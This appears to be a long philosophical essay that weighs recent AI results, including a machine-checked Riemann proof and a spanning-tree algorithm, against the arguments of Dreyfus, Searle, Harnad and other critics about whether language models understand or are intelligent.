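A new answer may still be wrong, and a reader may be too generous to notice. The octopus on the telegraph cable could reply "Cool idea, great job!" and be believed because the person at the other end was willing to supply the meaning. A proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't fill gaps, and confident wording doesn't help. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what people had to check besides the steps. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have proved an easier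 theorem under the same name. Two programs confirmed that the proof ended in exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

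Luck does not explain finding a long proof either. If each line had only two plausible successors, a hundred lines would allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, continuations. A checker can reject lines that do not follow, but it cannot identify which valid lines will help complete the proof. The model, the mathematician or both must suggest promising steps.

Alpöge, a number theorist, guided Claude for months, so the human contribution was large. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted this with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Lean code does not record who had which idea. The Riemann proof is therefore excellent evidence that Alpöge and Claude together did more than copy, but weaker evidence about what Claude would have done alone.

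In another result from 2026, researchers published a computer science algorithm whose main ideas came from an AI model. Given a list of possible cables between towns and the price of each, the algorithm finds the cheapest set that connects every town, called a minimum spanning tree. Since 1995, computer scientists had known a method whose average running time grows only in proportion to the number of cables, but it relies on random choices. They had looked for decades for a method that was as fast without random choices, and the new algorithm is one. The model's share is much clearer here than in the previous result, but the assurance that the algorithm works comes from human experts rather than a proof checker.

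Neither result shows that a model can explain what it has found. Alpöge released no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. Its second draft takes 265 pages to reduce the hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. These results won't satisfy someone who thinks understanding a proof means being able to say in a few sentences why it works.

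### The dispute in *Nature*

Nine months before the Riemann proof, four researchers at the University of California, San Diego declared the question of machine intelligence settled, arguing in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their main argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that with other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", but infer it from what they say and do, and that we should judge machines the same way.

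Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a certain rash, fever and cough diagnoses measles because it best explains the whole pattern, although each symptom could have another cause. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three levels of evidence in the article. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert achievement, such as gold medals at mathematical olympiads, and the third is revolutionary discovery, which few people make. The four thought that models had reached the first two levels and that nobody should demand the third.

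They dismissed several familiar objections by pointing to cases where people would not apply them. They argued that intelligence does not depend on moving about, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that an oracle that answered every question correctly but never acted unprompted would still be intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story called this inconsistent. If general intelligence means doing what humans can do, he argued, it is odd to call it bias to include tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the article slips between general intelligence and "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. The complaint is fair, but it is more about the label than the evidence.

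Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection on the same page, drawing on Block's argument that a large enough lookup table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Defenders can answer that an inference to the best explanation only has to consider available explanations, and no such table could exist. Maudlin replied that the table's size was irrelevant to his objection, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can pass such tests without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

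Maudlin's comparison with fruit is more persuasive. In an ordinary shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple is real. Someone who knows that the shop also sells wax apples has to look harder, and is not prejudiced for doing so. Companies build language models to produce the kind of text that people write, so human-sounding text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. Just as biting an apple shows whether it is wax, better tests could provide stronger evidence about models, so the weakness of the current evidence is a reason to demand such tests, not to ignore the results.

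Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, doubt that the usual tests are rigorous enough. They point out that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new photographs, and nobody credits them with human reasoning. Companies also train models on material that resembles the tests, and the models can then fail when real conditions change slightly. In a study that Quattrociocchi worked on, models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria, and they gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgement because there was little evidence.

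Gilestro draws nearly the opposite lesson from that study. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the non-expert participants did no better than chance. It seems unfair to call the models' success an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure a different method. A system can be more accurate overall and still not notice when it should be unsure. That weakness matters to anyone who relies on the system, but it does not mean its accurate judgements were luck.

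Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős mostly showed fast recombination of known techniques. That was a reasonable summary at the time. But a definition of recombination broad enough to include the later unit distance construction, spanning tree algorithm and Riemann proof would also include most human mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' emphasis on reliability has held up better, and *Humanity's First Exam* supports it.

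The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026), arguing that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. On this view, the statistical prediction of tokens already explains what language models do, so there is no need to add understanding. To establish that a model is intelligent, someone would have to find behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

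Vannacci's standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action through the firing of neurons, people would fail the test, although they would be no less intelligent. Explaining a system by its small parts is compatible with explaining it by what those parts do together. The voltages in a calculator fully account for its display, but the calculator is still adding. Vannacci also treats the training procedure as the mechanism, but the procedure reveals little about the method it produces, as the network that adds by rotating angles shows.

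### Strange intelligence

Critics treat mistakes such as confusing small kiwis with missing ones as decisive evidence that AI systems are not intelligent, while defenders treat proofs of famous theorems as decisive evidence that they are. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that both sides assume a single scale of intelligence, with calculators near the bottom and people higher up. On such a scale, one absurd mistake would put a machine far below people.

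Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and surroundings, but there is no neutral way to weigh one goal against another. Apes cannot spell, and people cannot detect electrical fields in water. We should expect a machine built differently from a brain to have different strengths and to make mistakes that look bizarre to us. Some optical illusions make people see equal lines as unequal, but nobody concludes that people do not understand length. So neither an odd failure nor a high IQ score is enough to tell whether a system has general intelligence.

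*Humanity's First Exam* fits this account well, since the skills that people found hardest tended to be easiest for models. But the account explains less about understanding a particular subject. A person fooled by an optical illusion can still measure the lines and accept the result, whereas a model that subtracts the small kiwis gets wrong the very thing the question was testing. A general point about strangeness cannot settle how much such a mistake matters, which depends on how often it recurs and whether the model can correct it.

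### How far one result should move someone

Probability theory offers a way to weigh successes and failures together. Suppose someone is deciding between two accounts of how a model handles mathematical problems. On the "recall" account, it reproduces stored answers and close variations of them, and on the "method" account, it has general ways of working answers out. The person is sceptical at first and gives the method account a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25).

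Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of two probabilities, the probability of the result if the method account is true and its probability if the recall account is true. All the numbers here are invented:

| Result | Probability if "method" | Probability if "recall" | Ratio | New odds | New probability of "method" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Solves a textbook problem | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 21% |
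| Solves an altered version | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.79 | 44% |
| Proves a new theorem, with a machine check | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 15.8 | 94% |
| Fails another altered problem | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1/7 | 2.3 | 69% |

The textbook problem hardly matters, because both accounts predict success. The new theorem matters most. Its probability is only 20% under the method account, but it is far lower under the recall account. The later failure makes the method account a good deal less probable, but doesn't outweigh the evidence from the proof. In reality, the person should also consider a third account, that the system has an uneven mixture of partial methods. This predicts both the proof and the failure better than either of the other accounts.

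The calculation can mislead if people hear only about the successes. Gilestro describes how Feng and colleagues tried a research system on 700 open problems posed by Erdős and got five apparently new and correct solutions. If recall alone succeeded at the invented rate of 0.01, it would solve about seven of the 700, so five successes would be no evidence of a method. The researchers therefore also searched the system's reasoning for signs that it had drawn on existing solutions. Human guidance can also shrink the ratio towards 1, because a proof becomes more likely on either account when an expert supplies the main ideas.

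Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the exercise still exposes one kind of mistake. Someone who thinks each possible result is equally likely on both accounts will have a ratio of 1 in every row, so the results cannot change their view.

### What would count against scepticism

Gilestro thinks many critics of language models are in this position, and compares them with the first readers of Phillis Wheatley. Wheatley was an enslaved African in Boston who published a book of accomplished poems in 1773, after eighteen prominent citizens had examined her and attested that she wrote them. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. He named no fault she could have corrected, so nothing she wrote could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that the comparison applies only to the form of the reasoning, not to the wrong done to her.

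Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving and to name the result at which they would give up the charge of mimicry. The result must be something that a researcher could test, it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the sceptic must name it before it happens. For the claims in this section, such commitments could look like this:

| Sceptical claim | Result that would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
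|---|---|---|
| Models only repeat what they have read | A correct answer to a question that nobody had answered | Met in mathematics, with varying human help |
| Models rely on the familiar wording of problems | Equal success on new versions that outsiders write after training | Largely met on text questions, but not on visual ones |
| Models cannot do original research alone | An invention equal to a good human one that they have not seen | Met for some mathematical problems, but not in Epoch's test |

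Using the last row as a test of intelligence in general would break Gilestro's second rule, since most intelligent people have never invented anything of the kind. It is a fair test of whether models can replace researchers. Searle's view does not fit in the table, because it does not predict what a machine will fail to do. Gilestro considers a missing ingredient with no observable effects an unnecessary addition to the theory. Searle would answer that people each observe the ingredient in themselves.

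The demand also applies to defenders, though Gilestro says less about this. Someone who explains every success as a sign of intelligence and every absurd mistake as a sign of strange intelligence has stopped learning from the results, as Jefferson did. Defenders could commit, for instance, to lowering their estimate if models trained in 2027 still give different answers to the same easy question when it is reworded.

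## Whether Dreyfus and Searle have been answered

Hubert Dreyfus made the kind of commitment that Gilestro asks of sceptics, and John Searle did not. A few weeks before Dreyfus died in 2017, Daniel Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus, unlike Searle, had been "prepared to put his money where his mouth was". Martin and Williams, who quote the interview, show that Dennett got the details of the chess forecast wrong, but the contrast is fair. Dreyfus said that certain kinds of program would fail at certain tasks, so the performance of later machines is evidence for or against most of what he wrote. Searle imagined a program that never failed, so better machines matter to his argument only if they work so differently from that program that his reasoning no longer applies to them.

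### Verdicts since 2025

Searle died in September 2025, aged 93. According to Mind Matters (2025), the philosopher Edward Feser complained that the major newspapers had taken little notice, although they had published obituaries of Dennett and Jerry Fodor. The Guardian's *John Searle obituary* (2025) followed on 5 October and stated in its subtitle that the Chinese room "rebuts the idea that computers can think as humans do". Philosophy Now's *John Searle 1932 2025* extended the argument to language models, which it described as working "without genuine understanding".

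Mishra once shared the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's hope that the right arrangement of symbols might produce intelligence. In *We Are All Living in Searle's Chinese Room* (2025), Mishra now thinks "Searle might have been right all along" and calls language models "Chinese Rooms made manifest", on the grounds that they manipulate tokens without comprehension. But the room was supposed to prove that point, so the models illustrate Searle's argument without adding a new one.

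Other philosophers, such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye, reach Searle's conclusion by arguing from the intentions that speakers need, not from the Chinese room. At the opposite extreme, Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) calls ChatGPT a "complete cognitive agent". Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, at least for subjects in which correct answers can be specified.

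In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject an argument that language models cannot think because they are not rational, and suggest that if the models think at all, they probably do so only by association. For example, hearing "salt" may bring "pepper" to mind without being a reason to believe anything about pepper. This suggestion fits some of the shortcuts that researchers have found inside models, but it fits the network that adds by rotating angles less well, because each step in that network contributes to a method for getting the right answer.

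The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus on whether Searle's argument is sound. It quotes Julian Baggini, who says many think functionalism never recovered from the argument, and Dennett, who calls it "clearly a fallacious and misleading" one. Rapaport notes that nobody has produced a generally accepted argument that any essential part of cognition is beyond computation, with the possible exception of conscious experience. Neither Searle nor Dreyfus has therefore established a limit that most specialists accept, though the lack of such an argument does not prove that all cognition is computable.

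### Dreyfus's claims and what machines now do

Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), reassess Dreyfus in light of hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and stored knowledge. They conclude that such systems have come closer to disproving his claims about common sense but have not done so. One of their examples is a driverless car that must hit either a person or a pole. It will usually hit the pole, but they think this only resembles ethical reasoning, because engineers built in the preference.

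That may be right about the car, but it replaces Dreyfus's original question with Searle's. Dreyfus asked in 1965 what computers could be made to do. If a machine behaves sensibly in situations that nobody prepared it for, his forecast was wrong, whether or not the machine really reasons. Schuering and Schmid are closer to Dreyfus when they say that people can reinterpret a rule to handle a new kind of problem, because one can test that ability.

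They also argue that developers may be the main obstacle to creative machines, since nobody can put into words how to be creative. This was a serious problem for people who wrote programs by hand. It is much less serious for a network that learns from examples, because its designers do not have to describe the skill. Dreyfus's main claims need separate verdicts for the same reason:

| Dreyfus's claim | What current systems show | What remains in dispute |
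|---|---|---|
| Skill does not consist in following rules | Networks learned go and translation from examples or practice, without an expert's rules | Whether the arithmetic inside a network counts as following rules |
| Nobody can program a machine to see what is relevant | Nobody wrote such a program, but models that learned from text usually pick out what matters in a conversation | Whether they can do it in situations unlike those they learned from |
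| Intelligence needs a body, needs and a shared way of life | Models with none of these prove theorems and converse on almost any subject | How far they depend on people who have all three, and how much more physical skill requires |

The first claim has held up well as a description of experts and as a warning to the builders of expert systems, but less well as a claim about computers. A network runs on a digital machine that follows exact rules for multiplying and adding, and following those rules produces a skill that no expert could have written down. Dreyfus had allowed for something like this when he accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. But he was wrong to think that real progress on go or everyday language required a different sort of computer.

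### Human practice in stored form

People know not to check their phones during a job interview, which is Schuering and Schmid's example of common sense. Dreyfus thought that people gained such knowledge by growing up in a community and that programmers could not list it all. But people also leave traces of it in advice columns, novels and complaints about job applicants. A model trained on these texts can learn the custom without having had an interview or been given the rule.

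Martin and Williams think Dreyfus overlooked this possibility. They call the grandmaster games stored in Deep Blue a "material sedimentation of human intelligence". They see ChatGPT's training text in much the same way, and even compare Deep Blue's store of games to an early large language model.

The comparison is useful but goes too far. Deep Blue could use its stored games only when a position recurred, whereas a language model can respond to sentences nobody has written before. AlphaZero is another exception, since it had no human games to draw on. A system can therefore get round Dreyfus's argument either by using recorded human practice or by practising against a clear standard of success.

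Martin and Williams prefer to see ChatGPT as part of an "extended-mind cyborg", in which people supply the training text and the prompts. This view fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge guided for months, better than it fits the mathematical results that OpenAI obtained from single prompts. Martin and Williams also found ChatGPT weak at deductive logic, but the machine-checked proofs of 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

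Their account leaves Dreyfus with a weaker version of his claim about a shared way of life. He used gift-giving as an example of a skill that no reward rule could capture, since returning the same gift at once may be an insult. A language model can explain why it is an insult because people who give gifts have written about it. So the machine does not need to belong to the community, but for customs of this kind there has to be a community for it to learn from, and it may be unreliable about whatever the members never write down.

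### A freeway closure and a robot arm

A driverless car tests Dreyfus's views on bodies and relevance better than a chatbot does, because it has sensors, moves among people and has to act in time. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Fortune reported the episode in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

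Most drivers who see patrol cars blocking the lanes realise at once that they are meant to stop, not overtake, even if they have never met a roadblock like this. Dreyfus would have recognised the difficulty, because a patrol car can be an obstacle or an instruction depending on the situation. We cannot tell from the car's behaviour alone what its software computed, and it may have identified the police correctly and then chosen badly. But this is the kind of error he expected from machines that lack a general familiarity with the human world. People also had to notice that something was wrong and decide what to change, as he had said of earlier networks.

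Fortune also reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over the same distance. The company was still giving over half a million rides a week on city streets, where cyclists swerve, delivery vans double-park and children run after balls.

The two pieces of evidence are compatible. A crash rate mostly reflects common situations, while Dreyfus was most concerned about unusual ones that nobody had foreseen. A car that never gets tired or distracted can be much safer than people on average and still do something at a roadblock that no sober adult would do. The crash record does refute the idea that a machine must have human needs and feelings to cope with a busy street. But the roadblock is a reason to doubt that the machine copes the way people do, and it suggests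 that the relevance problem now causes rare failures rather than preventing machines from working in the real world.

Experiments with robot arms raise the question of whether understanding has to start with a body. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported on RT-2, a model trained on text and pictures from the web before it was trained to control a robot. When told to pick up the extinct animal, the robot could choose a toy dinosaur from the objects on a table, although its training with the arm had not covered which animals were extinct. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training.

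A robot that fails more than a third of the time on a table top is far from moving around a kitchen as easily as a person does, so Dreyfus may still be right that physical skill takes a great deal of physical experience. But what a disembodied system had learned from the web nearly doubled the robot's success rate, though on Dreyfus's account it should have been of little use to a body.

### Wright's map of meaning

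Searle's critics have also appealed to what networks learn. In *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* (February 2024), the journalist Robert Wright pronounced the Chinese room argument dead. He argued that Searle's room contains only rules for turning some symbols into others, whereas a language model connects its words to meaning.

Wright explains the connection with a graph on which each animal gets a score for how deadly it is and another for how fast it is. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The distances between them follow from Pythagoras's theorem:

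- rattlesnake to scorpion: √(3² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.2
- rattlesnake to tiger: √(2² + 7²) = √53 ≈ 7.3

On this map the rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion than to the tiger. A language model builds a far larger map, with thousands of dimensions, and uses it to choose its words. Wright concludes that such a model has semantics as well as syntax. He answers the objection that the map relates words only to other words by pointing to models that accept pictures. One of these can identify an apple through a phone's camera and then suggest desserts to make with it.

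Wright correctly says that a model contains much more than a list of replies, but he is wrong to think that Searle had considered only systems without such structure. Searle's original target, Roger Schank's programs, had scripts that linked ordering to eating and waiters to menus. A script is a small, hand-made map of how things are related, and Searle put one in the room as the first batch of Chinese symbols. He thought it made no difference, because the man could use it without knowing what it was about. He gave the same answer about cameras, which he said would only bring in more symbols.

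Much also depends on Wright's proposed definition of understanding, under which a system understands if it processes information with structures that serve the same functions as those the human brain uses to understand. This definition is sensible for research because researchers can compare a network with a brain. But it is a form of functionalism, the view Searle was attacking. Someone who accepts the definition no longer needs the map to defeat the Chinese room, and the map will not be decisive for anyone who rejects it.

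### Running a language model by hand

Whether Searle's argument reaches learned networks depends partly on whether a person could do a network's work. Most of that work is multiplying numbers by the model's parameters and adding up the results. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2, 1 and 3, and its parameters for them are 0.5, −1 and 2. Its total is

(2 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) + (3 × 2) = 1 − 1 + 6 = 6.

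Starting from zero, this takes three multiplications and three additions, or two operations for each parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 14 billion operations to produce one token. Attention adds some more, but not many if the text is short. There are about 31.6 million seconds in a year, so a man who did one operation a second without ever stopping would need

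14,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 440 years.

To read a ten-token question and write a ten-token reply, he would have to do the calculation about twenty times, which would take between 8,000 and 9,000 years. His instructions would be fairly short, but the parameters, printed 500 to a page, would fill 28,000 books of 500 pages. At the end of each round he would have a list of probabilities for the next Chinese character, roll dice to choose a character and copy it out. The dice also remove a difference that Mishra mentions, that language models are probabilistic and Searle's room was not.

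Like the estimate Dennett cited for the brain, these figures seriously weaken the intuition behind the room. They also make Searle's answer to the systems reply harder to imagine, because the man would have to memorise 28,000 books. The thought experiment's appeal to first-hand experience is somewhat weaker too. Producing a single token would take eleven clerks working forty years each, one after another, so nobody with a normal lifespan could run the program and report what it was like.

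The logic of the argument does not change, however. Searle needed only that a person could in principle run the program by hand, and the calculation shows how. An immortal clerk could look up the numbers for "apple", multiply them correctly for centuries and never find out that they had anything to do with fruit. So if the Chinese room argument worked against Schank's programs, it also works against language models, even though their networks have learned maps of meaning.

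The Chinese room did not work as a proof against Schank's programs, because the man's ignorance does not show that nothing else in the room understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Jack Copeland applied this criticism to networks. Searle had said of storms that a simulation need not share the properties of the original, and Copeland pointed out that the original need not share the properties of the simulation either. So if the man simulates a network without understanding Chinese, that does not show that the network fails to understand it. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* quotes a related point by the computer scientist John McCarthy, that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process with those of another that the first is carrying out.

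The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions a mathematical result that some networks whose parameters are real numbers, with infinitely many digits, can do things that no ordinary computer can. This result doesn't exempt language models from Searle's Chinese room argument, because they store each parameter with a limited number of digits and run on ordinary computers.

Wright's map is more useful as an addition to the systems reply. *Verbal parity*, an essay on the website LessWrong, credits the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson with a "cognitive structure reply". On this view, a room that merely matched symbols would understand nothing, but one that worked out its answers from an internal model of the world would understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can then cite the internal model as well as the good answers. The representation of the board that researchers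 found inside Othello-GPT is such a model. Findings like this make it more plausible that the whole system understands, but only to people who already think that understanding could consist in having and using such a model.

### A rulebook that has to generalise

Choi asks what the rulebook in Searle's room would have to contain. Someone outside could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. A finite book cannot list all the answers, so it must contain a method for multiplying.

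To measure the difference between a list and a method, Choi divides the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of its description in bits. A table of products for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its score is log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. Suppose that a program for multiplying numbers of any length takes up 10,000 bits, and count one answer for each problem:

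| Numbers to multiply | Score of a lookup table | Score of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 digit | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| Up to 3 digits | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| Up to 10,000 digits | Practically zero | 6.6 |

The table does better on the smallest problems, but its score shrinks as the numbers get longer, while the program's score grows without limit. Choi says a system *knows* a subject if its score grows without limit, and only memorises otherwise.

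The argument about the rulebook requires more than the room needs to pass for a person, since no Chinese speaker can multiply numbers of any length and the room could refuse to try. But even a table limited to the sums and conversations people can manage would be too large to build. Choi is therefore right that a real rulebook would have to generalise, and the common picture of someone in the room looking up replies is mistaken.

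Choi's claim to have refuted Searle's premise is less convincing. Choi argues that where we can specify what is correct, the right syntax is enough to produce correct answers, and then treats meaning as an arrangement of operations that produces them. But Searle granted from the beginning that the room's answers were correct. He denied that correct answers, and the operations behind them, are enough for meaning. By Choi's standard, a short program knows multiplication. That is a reasonable use of "knows", but Searle could accept it and still say that the program doesn't understand that 12 could be a number of eggs.

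### What Searle's defenders can say

Edward Feser has long given more weight to Searle's later argument that a physical process is a computation only in relation to someone who interprets it. A defender of Searle can use this argument against Wright. Wright himself labelled the axes of his graph "deadly" and "fast". The man in the room has only columns of figures, and we are interpreting them when we call them a map of animals. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks distances between vectors are meanings in themselves. It is less effective against someone who thinks the figures are about animals because of where they came from or how a machine with a camera uses them.

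Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, defends Searle but concedes more to AI. In *Language writ large* (2025), he admits that nobody fully understands how ChatGPT does so well, but denies that it understands what it writes. He relies on the fact that a program is the same program whatever runs it. If running the program were enough for understanding, Searle would understand Chinese when he ran it himself, and he can tell that he does not. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope" because it lets an outsider see into another system's mind, which is normally impossible.

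The periscope works only for a system that is nothing but a program. A robot also senses and acts, and Searle could not become the robot just by doing its calculations. So Harnad, unlike Searle, does not use the room against a robot that could do everything people do. This makes his conclusion easier to defend, but the periscope has the same flaw as the original argument, because it shows only what the man understands. A believer in virtual minds would say that the mind to examine is the one the running program creates.

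Harnad's other argument does not depend on the man in Searle's room. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, he discusses a colleague's suggestion that engineers could add video and a robot's hands to a language model and let it connect the words it already has to things. Harnad replies that people learn a category by learning what to do with its members, such as which mushrooms to eat and which to leave alone, rather than by attaching a word to an object. A name can come later. About a thousand words learned this way would be enough to define all the rest. Until a robot has them, he thinks, a language model in its head would be as useless as "a bible to a baby".

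This answers Wright better than repeating that a camera supplies only symbols. A model that calls a mushroom poisonous has nothing at stake, and its training may never have required it to do anything with a mushroom except describe it. But Harnad's prediction about robots looks too strong, because RT-2 learned words before movements, and the words helped. Harnad could answer that RT-2 had also learned from pictures, so it was never a pure language model, and that its abilities fall far short of a person's. Both points are true, but they concern how much grounding current machines have and don't show that grounding must start with the senses.

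### If understanding requires consciousness

Many people now take the Chinese room to be about consciousness. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) described it as an argument that AI could never be conscious. Searle himself summarised it that way in 2010, but Wright points out that Searle's 1980 article presented it as an argument about understanding.

Requiring understanding to be conscious protects Searle's conclusion in one respect, because a machine without consciousness would then not understand, however good its internal map is. But someone who argues like this needs a reason to think that the machine is not conscious. The Chinese room does not provide one, since the man in it can report only on his own experience, not on that of any second mind. The appeal to consciousness therefore replaces the 1980 argument with two further claims, that understanding must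 be conscious and that programs cannot produce consciousness, and each needs its own defence.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued for something like the second claim in *The Atlantic* in June 2026. Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* summarises his main example. If someone asks a language model to write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody thinks it has created two conscious men. If the characters are instead a helpful chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's lines, Chiang thinks the chatbot is still just as fictional as the model's Caesar.

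Chiang's example is a good reason not to believe a chatbot's remarks about its feelings, since the model could write equally moving lines for Caesar, but it has less to do with understanding. A human novelist who writes lines for Caesar and Khan understands those lines, although neither character exists. Similarly, the system that writes the helpful chatbot's lines could understand them even if the chatbot is a fiction. Chiang's example leaves that possibility open, whereas Searle's original claim was that no program could give a system such understanding.

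Tying understanding to consciousness also makes it hard to see what difference understanding makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia imagines a man telling his robot companion how sad it is that the robot understands nothing. The robot replies that a philosopher proved this ages ago, then returns to their discussion of unreliable narrators in Brontë. If the robot can do everything a person can do, then what it lacks has no observable effect. Wright complains that the claim has become "impervious to counterargument".

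Harnad accepts much of this. He says that understanding is partly the ability to do things, which ChatGPT has "to an astounding extent", and partly what it feels like to understand. He also admits that once we have explained everything people can do, feeling seems to have no role left. But he points out that the same puzzle arises for human beings. Even if a god told us which creatures feel, we would still not know how or why they do. People do feel, so feeling can be real without making a detectable difference.

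Anyone who calls conscious understanding an empty idea because no test can detect it would have to say the same about their own experience. This is the best answer to that complaint, and it is sound. But if no test can distinguish a machine that feels from one that does not, confident denial is as unjustified as confident belief. Critics cannot conclude that a machine lacks conscious understanding merely from the fact that it runs a program.

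In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a set of exchanges from June 2026, Harnad nevertheless says he is as sure that language models do not feel as he is that people do. He bases this on empathy rather than proof, and admits that empathy is fallible. He says so many users disagree because, until recently, people had never met anything but other humans that could hold a conversation, so they evolved no protection against cheats. He thinks language models are cheats because they work from the words of countless people to whom things really mattered.

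This explains well why fluent talk about feelings should not persuade us. Claude, one of the two models in the exchange, objected that Harnad's own empathy evolved under the same conditions and may be no better at judging chatbots. The objection is correct. If human instincts about minds are unreliable when applied to machines, they are unreliable whether people sense that somebody is there or that nobody is.
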